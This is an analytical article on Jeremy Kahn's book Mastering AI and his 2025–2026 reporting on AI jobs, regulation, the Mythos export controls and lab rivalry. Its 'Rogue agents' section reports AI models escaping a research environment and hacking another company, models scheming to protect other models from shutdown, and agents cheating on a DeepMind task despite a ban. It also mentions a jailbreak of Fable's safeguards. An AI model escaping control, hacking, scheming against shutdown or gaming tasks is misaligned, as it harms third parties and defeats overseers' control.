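Kahn hopes that AI "copilots", assistants for particular professions, will reduce inequality. The United States has too few accountants, for instance, and a copilot might let someone with a two-year bookkeeping degree do some of their work. Clients would pay less, and people in insecure service jobs could return to the middle class. Some highly paid professionals would earn less, as he concedes, and this would account for part of the fall in inequality.

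About a year after publication, Kahn sounded less certain. On The Minor Consult, a podcast hosted by the dean of Stanford's medical school, he said companies were planning to hire far fewer programmers, especially junior ones, and that call centres might grow without adding as many staff. He still expected new kinds of work to appear, but he didn't know whether the small businesses that AI makes possible would make up for the jobs companies no longer need.

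### Existential risk

The book covers extinction in one 15-page chapter, just before the conclusion. In his announcement, Kahn called the chance that a superintelligent AI could pose an existential risk "remote—but not completely nonexistent". He thought it wise to devote "some effort" to removing that risk, provided this did not take attention or work away from AI's more immediate problems. He made the same insurance argument in his 2022 newsletter, and he still gives no numerical estimate of the risk.

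The reasons he gave Alation are mostly about timing. He didn't expect AGI within five years, because AI systems need many more examples than a person does to learn a subject. He also saw no sign of an "intelligence explosion", in which a system rapidly improves itself.

People who think the danger is much larger worry more about what happens once superintelligence exists. Kokotajlo, the researcher who left OpenAI after losing trust in its leadership, told Rodriguez that he expects AI takeover and human extinction by default. He thinks the AI could pursue its goals better without people, not that it would hate them. He puts the odds of a better future at roughly 25–30%. In that future, countries use hardware checks to enforce agreements on AI development and decide democratically what values the systems should have. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Mounk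 that the "it" in the title is artificial superintelligence.

If Kokotajlo and Soares are right, slow progress only postpones the danger. To call it remote, Kahn would also need grounds for thinking that people could control such a system. He discusses methods such as constitutional AI, in which Anthropic gives its model Claude written principles and has it check its answers against them. He told Alation that this worked relatively well, but that people could still get Claude to break its rules. That is encouraging for today's chatbots, but it is little evidence that the method would work on a system much more capable than the people who wrote the principles.

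The opposite objection, which Bender and Narayanan raised against the 2023 pause letter, is that the whole subject is a distraction. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later set out a broader view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject "fast takeoff" scenarios and see no need to plan for the world beyond them. Kahn shares their doubts about a takeoff and their concern for present harms, but he still wants some insurance. Whether that insurance would distract from present harms depends on whether the same money and researchers would otherwise go to them. Telling people not to let one concern crowd out the other doesn't settle that question.

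### Keeping people in charge

Kahn's most important remedy is to keep human judgement and empathy central in decisions with serious consequences, such as in policing, war, lending and welfare. This closely follows the position of Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who built the first chatbot, Eliza, in 1966 and was dismayed when people confided in it. Weizenbaum concluded that software, however well it performed, should never make irreversible decisions or replace people in work that requires respect, understanding and love. Kahn agrees that AI cannot have real empathy because it has no lived experience.

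Having a person approve automated decisions isn't enough. Kahn learned from NASA that people who only monitor an automated system soon stop paying attention. The agency introduced random faults to keep astronauts alert. In MIT Sloan Management Review's interview, the co-host Sam Ransbotham recalled an experiment from the book in which people kept following a robot that had repeatedly made mistakes. So a welfare officer who approves hundreds of automated recommendations a day might offer very little protection. Kahn's remedy requires giving that officer a real part in the work, which uses up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

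He also wants to change how the industry measures progress. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a computer should count as intelligent if an interrogator reading typed answers couldn't tell it from a person. Kahn calls this test AI's "original sin" because it led researchers to build systems that match people and therefore might replace them. He would prefer benchmarks that measure how well people perform when working with AI. A medical benchmark would measure whether patients do better when doctors use the system, whereas American regulators often accept tests on historical data. A benchmark for an accounting copilot would measure whether accountants using it catch fraud, rather than whether the software can pass their professional exam.

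This rests on a factual claim in the jobs excerpt that "centaurs", teams of people and AI, perform better than either can alone. An experiment needs three groups to establish that: people working alone, AI working alone, and the two working together. The BCG experiment, as Khodabandeh described it, compared only consultants with and without ChatGPT, so it can't show that the consultants added anything to what the software would have produced. On the strategy task, the teams did worse than people alone, so the claim can't be true of every kind of work.

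A person and an AI work better as a team when each catches the other's errors. If the AI is usually right, a person may overrule it at the wrong moments, and the NASA findings suggest that the same person will miss many of its real mistakes. Kahn's benchmark would not show this unless it also reported the AI's score alone. His examples of what AI did badly, such as planning and developing novel ideas, describe the models of 2024, and the case for teams weakens wherever AI gets better at these tasks. The argument about wages and political power would still hold, but society would then be keeping people in some jobs that AI would do better alone.

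### The robot tax and regulation

A robot tax is meant to discourage companies from replacing people with machines. Some economists would base the tax on each machine's advantage over the workers it displaced, but Kahn thought this too complicated for a tax office. He proposed a cruder test, under which a company would pay if it was deploying AI, increasing its profits and carrying out mass layoffs at the same time. The authorities would assume that automation had caused the layoffs.

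| Company using AI | Profits | Jobs | Pays the tax? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank automates its back office | Rising | Mass layoffs | Yes |
| A struggling retailer automates to survive | Falling | Mass layoffs | No |
| A manufacturer shuts a plant because demand has moved abroad | Rising | Mass layoffs | Yes |
| A software company stops hiring junior programmers | Rising | No layoffs | No |

Kahn deliberately exempts the struggling retailer, since it might have had to dismiss people anyway. The manufacturer would be taxed for layoffs that AI didn't cause, which is close to an objection Satyen Sangani, Alation's chief executive, raised in the interview. Sangani also warned of side effects. When American law required labels on food containing sesame, some manufacturers added sesame to everything so that they wouldn't have to clean their production lines. The software company's case shows a larger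 gap, because the tax would not apply to reduced hiring, which Kahn himself later identified as one of AI's first effects on jobs.

Kahn wants a strong national agency to oversee AI and an international one to help countries use it safely and call out those that don't. He told Alation in autumn 2024 that Congress should pass a law setting out general principles and let a federal agency work out the details, which it could revise as the technology changed. He liked the risk-based approach of the European Union's AI Act, which puts much of the burden on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, though he thought it might be too heavy for small businesses.

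Kahn was more hesitant about liability. California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic harm from the largest models. Kahn thought it "a step in the right direction" and noted that many of its provisions would apply only after an incident that caused more than $500 million in damage. But he understood why developers of open-source models feared liability for what strangers might do with them. He also doubted that a company should answer for a flaw in a model it had bought and merely adapted. He objected mainly to California acting alone, because he wanted one federal law instead of 50 state ones.

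### Reception

Reviewers liked the book's balance. Publishers Weekly (2024) ranked it among the more convincing assessments of how AI will change society, and highlighted Kahn's discussion of crime hot spot prediction software that reproduced the racial bias in its training data. Kahn argues that engineers must make equality an explicit goal of such software alongside accuracy. In a blog review, Morris called the book a "brilliant, substantial contribution" to the business world.

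The main reservation about *Mastering AI* comes from Kirkus Reviews. Its reviewer found Kahn a reliable and fair-minded guide, but saw a "key weakness" in how anyone would devise and implement his "Goldilocks" solutions. The reviewer said governments had not dealt effectively with technology so far, and thought Kahn's hint of a social consensus on limits "more hopeful than realistic". The criticism is fair for the international agency, which would need rival governments to cooperate, but a little harsh for the robot tax and the ban on paid recommendations, which are specific enough to draft into law.

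Kahn's interviewers mostly shared his outlook, but Ransbotham challenged his advice that workers should be flexible, comparing it to telling investors to "buy low and sell high". Kahn said he wasn't sure he had "really great answers". He suggested making students and employees change their working methods more often, so they would get used to adapting.

Kahn later told The Minor Consult that when he wrote the book, he had not anticipated how quickly Chinese companies such as DeepSeek would catch up with Western ones, and that he had written an afterword for the paperback to cover such developments. The Chinese companies' cheap, capable models had spread the technology more widely and intensified the rivalry between the United States and China.

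## Kahn on regulation, lab rivalry and rogue AI agents, 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek's rise, which prompted the afterword to Kahn's paperback, was part of a wider change. In *Outside the U.S. and Europe, the momentum of China's open source AI*, Kahn (2025) reported in November that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were gaining users across much of the world, and gave Alibaba's Qwen as his example.

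A week later he reported on a dispute over whether ever larger language models would reach AGI. Sutskever, who had been among the strongest believers that they would, had now told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they never would, because they generalise poorly beyond their training data and, as Kahn had also argued in 2024, need far more examples than people do. Sutskever also thought such models would struggle to produce truly new knowledge. That now looks wrong, at least in mathematics, where Kahn was covering AI solutions to famous open problems within a year.

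### Safety as a selling point

The same newsletter, *How Anthropic's safety first approach won over big business* (Kahn, 2025), introduced his *Fortune* cover story on Anthropic. He had exclusive access to Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and also spoke to customers. He concluded that businesses preferred Anthropic's Claude models partly because they were good at coding and partly because the company's emphasis on safety made them seem less risky than competitors' models.

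In a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, Anthropic had 32% of business use, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. OpenAI objected that Menlo had invested in Anthropic and that the sample was small. It also said it had 1 million paying business customers to Anthropic's 330,000. HSBC measured spending instead and also put Anthropic first, with 40% to OpenAI's 29%. Anthropic could lead in spending even with fewer customers, since a few large customers can outspend many small ones. But none of these figures shows how far businesses chose Anthropic for its focus on safety rather than for how well its models code.

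Kahn thought Anthropic's success undercut the claim by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that the safety tests Anthropic wanted the government to require would slow the adoption of AI. But its success also gives Sacks an argument, because if customers already pay for safety, companies have a reason to provide it without a law. The case for a law is stronger where AI harms people who never bought it, such as the victims of a cyberattack, and sales figures can't show whether a law is needed there.

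Anthropic also gave Kahn an early look at a study of 132 of its engineers and researchers. They used Claude for about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. Some feared losing their coding skills and practised without Claude to keep them. The findings are self-reported, but they are more directly relevant to his book's warning about lost skills than the studies of GPS were.

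### Washington turns towards regulation

After a week in Washington, Kahn reported on 19 May in *The times they are a-changin’* (Kahn, 2026) that the Trump administration was moving from dismantling AI regulation towards a possible licensing regime. Under such a regime, a government must approve a model before its release.

Public opinion was one factor. Seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their communities, and two thirds told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Kahn wrote that the more populist of Trump's advisers had therefore taken AI policy away from Sacks and others from the venture capital world. OpenAI was also adjusting, and endorsed an Illinois safety bill much like one it had opposed in California.

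The other reason was Mythos, an Anthropic model that Kahn credited with "superhuman hacking skills". Anthropic had shared a version of it with selected companies so they could find and fix flaws in their software. The administration had reportedly stopped Anthropic from expanding the programme, and the Treasury secretary was helping to decide which foreign banks got access. Kahn already called this an ad hoc licensing regime.

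He also thought Mythos had made an international agreement more likely, since neither Washington nor Beijing wanted criminals or terrorists to have such a tool. The two governments had apparently agreed to talks on AI safety. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told him there was little evidence that American chip export controls had delayed China's military AI, though they probably slowed commercial use. *Fortune* later clarified the article to distinguish Feldgoise's exact words from Kahn's paraphrases and additions.

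Kahn concluded, prematurely, that Washington's hostility to AI regulation had "crumbled". Three days later he wrote that tech billionaires had convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order, according to a headline on Fortune's *Jeremy Kahn* author page. The administration still issued an order soon afterwards, but its text, as quoted by the newsletter Hyperdimensional, disclaimed any mandatory licensing requirement. Lobbying had reportedly weakened it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

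### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with additional safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The company had 90 minutes to act, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Amazon had warned officials about a jailbreak that could bypass Fable's safeguards and expose the model's hacking abilities.

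The government lifted the controls on Mythos after two weeks and on Fable a few days later. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 2 July, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that American policy was still a mess. He said the United States was operating "essentially a licensing regime" while officially denying it, and that officials seemed to be inventing opaque rules as they went along.

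Others shared his view. Transformer had described the order as a licensing regime, and Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, told Axios that things felt "very ad hoc". The terms of Fable's return also support the description. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government. OpenAI had also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request.

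But officials had first asked Anthropic to delay its new models, and Anthropic had released them anyway. A government with a working licensing regime could have stopped the launch. In June the US government's power was closer to recall, and it used that power without warning. Kahn's term better describes the situation after Anthropic promised to coordinate its launches.

He also argued that the damage "cannot be undone", because customers now knew that Washington could cut them off from American models. There is some evidence for this, as Britain's government began studying what losing access would cost, partly because of the June order. Yet Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May, according to Bloomberg, to $65 billion by August. Customers may have been arranging alternatives without leaving, which those figures wouldn't show.

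Kahn noted that the most capable open-weight alternatives were Chinese, and that Washington might eventually stop American companies from using them. Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. He expected that within months some open model would match Mythos's ability to carry out hacks by itself, and wrote that "we are almost certainly heading for trouble".

If he's right about the timing, controls on American models provide only a short delay. Chatham House similarly argued that tighter restrictions won't fully stop valuable technology from spreading, and that blocking a model just before release doesn't slow development. Kahn saw more promise in published standards and international cooperation but wasn't sure they would arrive in time.

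### The argument with David Sacks

In August, Sacks and Amodei argued publicly about who benefits from regulation. The investor Gavin Baker had said on Sacks's podcast that, according to people he trusted, Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Kahn (2026) described the dispute on 18 August in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* and took Amodei's side.

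Sacks had three objections. He accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that it could easily meet but startups and open-source developers could not. He said an AI agency would resemble the DMV, the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues, with models waiting for approval while China moved ahead without the same constraints. He also thought frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize" in the hands of a few companies and the government.

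Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on what the rules require. He said Anthropic had supported rules that exempted smaller companies or less capable models, so that the burden fell on frontier labs. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of compute.

Kahn argued that Sacks was offering a false choice between regulation and competition. He cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who likes to say that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI, which Kahn thought was still true at the federal level. Those rules probably reduce the number of restaurants somewhat, and big chains find them easier to follow. But the city still has more than 3,000, and the public is better off with food safety rules.

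His next example was cars. Most people support licensing drivers and inspecting vehicles, he wrote, and regulation isn't the main reason a few companies dominate car making. He pointed out that China already had stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. He added that the United States could exempt models built for national security, though he thought that was probably a bad idea. Finally, he wrote that the United States had won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

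These examples answer the claim that regulation must destroy competition or lose a race with a rival power. They are weaker against Sacks's more specific points:

| Kahn's comparison | Where it holds | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Thousands compete under safety rules | Opening a restaurant is cheap next to training a frontier model |
| Cars | Inspections can protect the public without causing concentration | The DMV licenses drivers; it doesn't approve each new car design |
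| Nuclear material | Strict rules didn't stop America from winning the Cold War | Governments kept tight control of the material, which is the centralisation Sacks fears |
| China's AI rules | China does regulate AI | Labelling content is very different from testing a model before release |

Kahn didn't answer the complaint about queues. A few months' delay may matter little to a new restaurant but a great deal to a model that competitors could overtake in that time. Exempting small companies, as Amodei suggests, deals with much of the worry about regulatory capture, but not with the problem of open-weight models. Kahn himself had written in July that nobody can keep safeguards on them, so a law requiring lasting safeguards on every powerful model would amount to a ban on powerful open-weight models, however small the developer. The restaurant comparison doesn't address this argument, which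 is Sacks's best.

The June shutdown, however, is good evidence for Kahn's position. The government had no AI regulator or published rules, yet it took a leading model offline at 90 minutes' notice. A formal process might be slower, but companies could plan for it.

Kahn remained cautious about the details of regulation. The headline of his 13 October newsletter, listed by Fortune, said that strict liability was gaining support but had "some big downsides". Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026), the law professor Ryan Calo said that American courts were unlikely to apply strict liability to AI under current law if they saw the technology as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, which is harder while the industry is still working out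 which precautions are reasonable.

A month later, Kahn (2026) predicted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang might hang on as CEO* that a spy scandal surrounding Huang would end his influence on American AI policy and strengthen the case for stricter chip controls and rules on open-source models. Nvidia had reinstated Huang by 24 November. His reinstatement doesn't refute a forecast about his influence in Washington, but two weeks was too short to confirm it.

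### Rogue agents

The August newsletter also contained a short item that would have helped Kahn's case. In July, OpenAI models had broken out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Kahn covered only the aftermath because he had been on holiday for three weeks. OpenAI had paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold. It was adding closer monitoring of its models' reasoning and stricter limits on their internet access.

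Kahn reported this without comment and didn't mention it in his reply to Sacks, even though a lab's own precautions had failed and another company had been harmed as a result. That failure is much better evidence than a restaurant on whether outsiders need protection from frontier labs.

He had been writing since the spring about unreliable and disobedient AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Fortune's list of his headlines includes one from March on agents' poor reliability and one from April on research that found models would secretly scheme to protect other models from shutdown. In June he covered Google DeepMind's plan to protect itself from its own agents.

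On 8 September he described an experiment in which DeepMind gave 100 agents about 70 hard maths problems and told them not to cheat. The agents could post to a shared board and message one another privately. About 9% cheated on their own, and another 5% joined in after others had started. Some of these decided that nobody would enforce the ban. Another 24% refused and tried to alert the group, while 62% didn't seem to notice. Kahn wrote that cheating had "proliferated", which is a strong word when only 5% joined in. The more useful finding may be that nearly a quarter of the agents raised the alarm but had no way to stop the cheating. DeepMind suggested peer audits with penalties, and giving agents approved channels where researchers could watch what they said to one another.

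Kahn gave his view of alignment in May, after roon, the OpenAI researcher, argued that companies willing to give up human oversight would outcompete those that insisted on it. Kahn replied that a very intelligent system should be able to explain its reasoning or at least report how confident it was. He accepted that total obedience could sometimes produce worse results, but thought a system that ignored people for some "greater good" was also a "fraught solution". His reply supports his book's case for keeping people in charge, but it doesn't answer roon's point about competition, because a company can maintain oversight and still lose its lead by doing so.

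### The Navier-Stokes race

That kind of competitive pressure was the subject of *OpenAI says it cracked one of math’s grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026), the main essay in the 8 September newsletter. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always work or can "blow up", with a quantity such as velocity becoming infinite. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for the answer. OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, at one point coordinating 10,000 agents, had proved that the equations can blow up.

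Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found a strikingly similar solution to part of the problem. They had used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Buckmaster said OpenAI had told him that it began work only after hearing rumours that Anthropic was close, and that it had at first steered its model towards a different approach. He wondered whether OpenAI had looked at his Codex sessions or trained the model on them. He said he got no answer when he asked about training.

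Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's project, denied using the pair's prompts or proofs to direct its agents. He said neither the researchers nor the agents had seen the work before its publication. The statements Kahn quoted did not specifically mention training data. Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck had wanted Alpöge's name off the paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. He further alleged that Bubeck had made threats about Buckmaster's career. Bubeck called the allegations against him "false and inflammatory" and publicly recognised the two mathematicians' priority.

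Kahn wrote that he didn't know whether Buckmaster's suspicion about the Codex sessions was true, but that "it sounds plausible". That judgment reflects OpenAI's reputation more than what happened. An innocent explanation is that OpenAI's model could have reached the approach from the work of two other mathematicians who had pioneered it.

*Fortune* corrected the essay the next day. Kahn had called Buckmaster "Burbank" in one place, misspelled the mathematician Terence Tao's first name, and got a detail of chess history wrong. The more important correction was to his account of what Buckmaster and Alpöge had discovered and how closely it resembled OpenAI's solution, because the suspicion of copying depends on that resemblance.

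Kahn was more certain about the rivalry. He called OpenAI's rush "frankly, ridiculous" and asked whether readers still wondered why the two companies were "racing one another to Armageddon". He also complained that it wasted money and computing power. Estimates put the cost at between $2 million and $22.5 million. Even the higher figure is tiny beside the $122 billion OpenAI had raised that spring, and the money paid for the solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI's admission that it took up the problem because of the rumours about Anthropic is better evidence for his concern. A company that changes its research plans within days to beat a competitor may find it hard to slow down for safety.

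Kahn thought Tao had identified a more important issue. Tao argued that AI companies were "strip-mining" open problems for answers without explaining the ideas or recording the failed attempts that often lead to new mathematics. Kahn predicted that all knowledge workers would soon face the same "crisis of meaning".

### "Welcome to the singularity"

In March, Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI,’* that nobody could agree on what AGI meant. In *Welcome to the singularity*, a magazine essay of 21 November, Kahn (2026) found a similar problem with the term "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI drives technological change faster than people can keep up. He reported that Musk, Altman, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the founders of the payments company Stripe all said it had begun, but that Hassabis placed humanity only "in the foothills".

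Much of his evidence came from Stripe. The number of companies incorporating through its Atlas service had more than doubled since January, and new sign-ups to Stripe had risen 50% in a year. The typical new customer was earning 50% more than its counterpart a year earlier. An analysis of census data also found 20% more one-person firms since 2025, but little change in the number of larger firms being formed. This suggests that AI has made it easier to run a business alone, but it doesn't show that people can no longer keep up with technological change. Some of Stripe's growth may also have come from taking business from its competitors.

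Mathematics fits the definition better, because AI was producing results in that field faster than people could absorb them. In October, OpenAI published 722 AI-generated papers addressing more than 370 open problems, and mathematicians expected to need months or years to understand them. Kahn treated the acceleration as indisputable, but left open whether it amounted to the singularity and whether AI might become conscious.

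Three days later he reported that "a quieter sense of panic" had gripped many researchers. In *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, Kahn (2026) cited an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October, mainly because of automation. METR gave a range from a 30% increase to a tripling. Anthropic had not let it examine how the company divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, so outsiders still lacked the kind of figure OpenAI's broken promise had been about. Kahn added that AI safety experts increasingly saw Anthropic as reckless, though its caution had impressed his corporate sources a year earlier.

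That week Alpöge had also used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Kahn saw this as another sign that the labs were "on the cusp" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own improved successors. Calls for a slowdown were growing more urgent. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, had asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

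In 2024 Kahn had called existential risk remote, largely because he expected slow progress. He did not explicitly revise that view in his newsletters of 19 May, 2 July, 18 August and 8 September 2026, despite the line about Armageddon. On 24 November he attributed the fear of losing control of AI to "many experts" and did not say he shared it. But if the labs really are close to recursive self-improvement, he can no longer call the risk remote on the grounds that progress will be slow.
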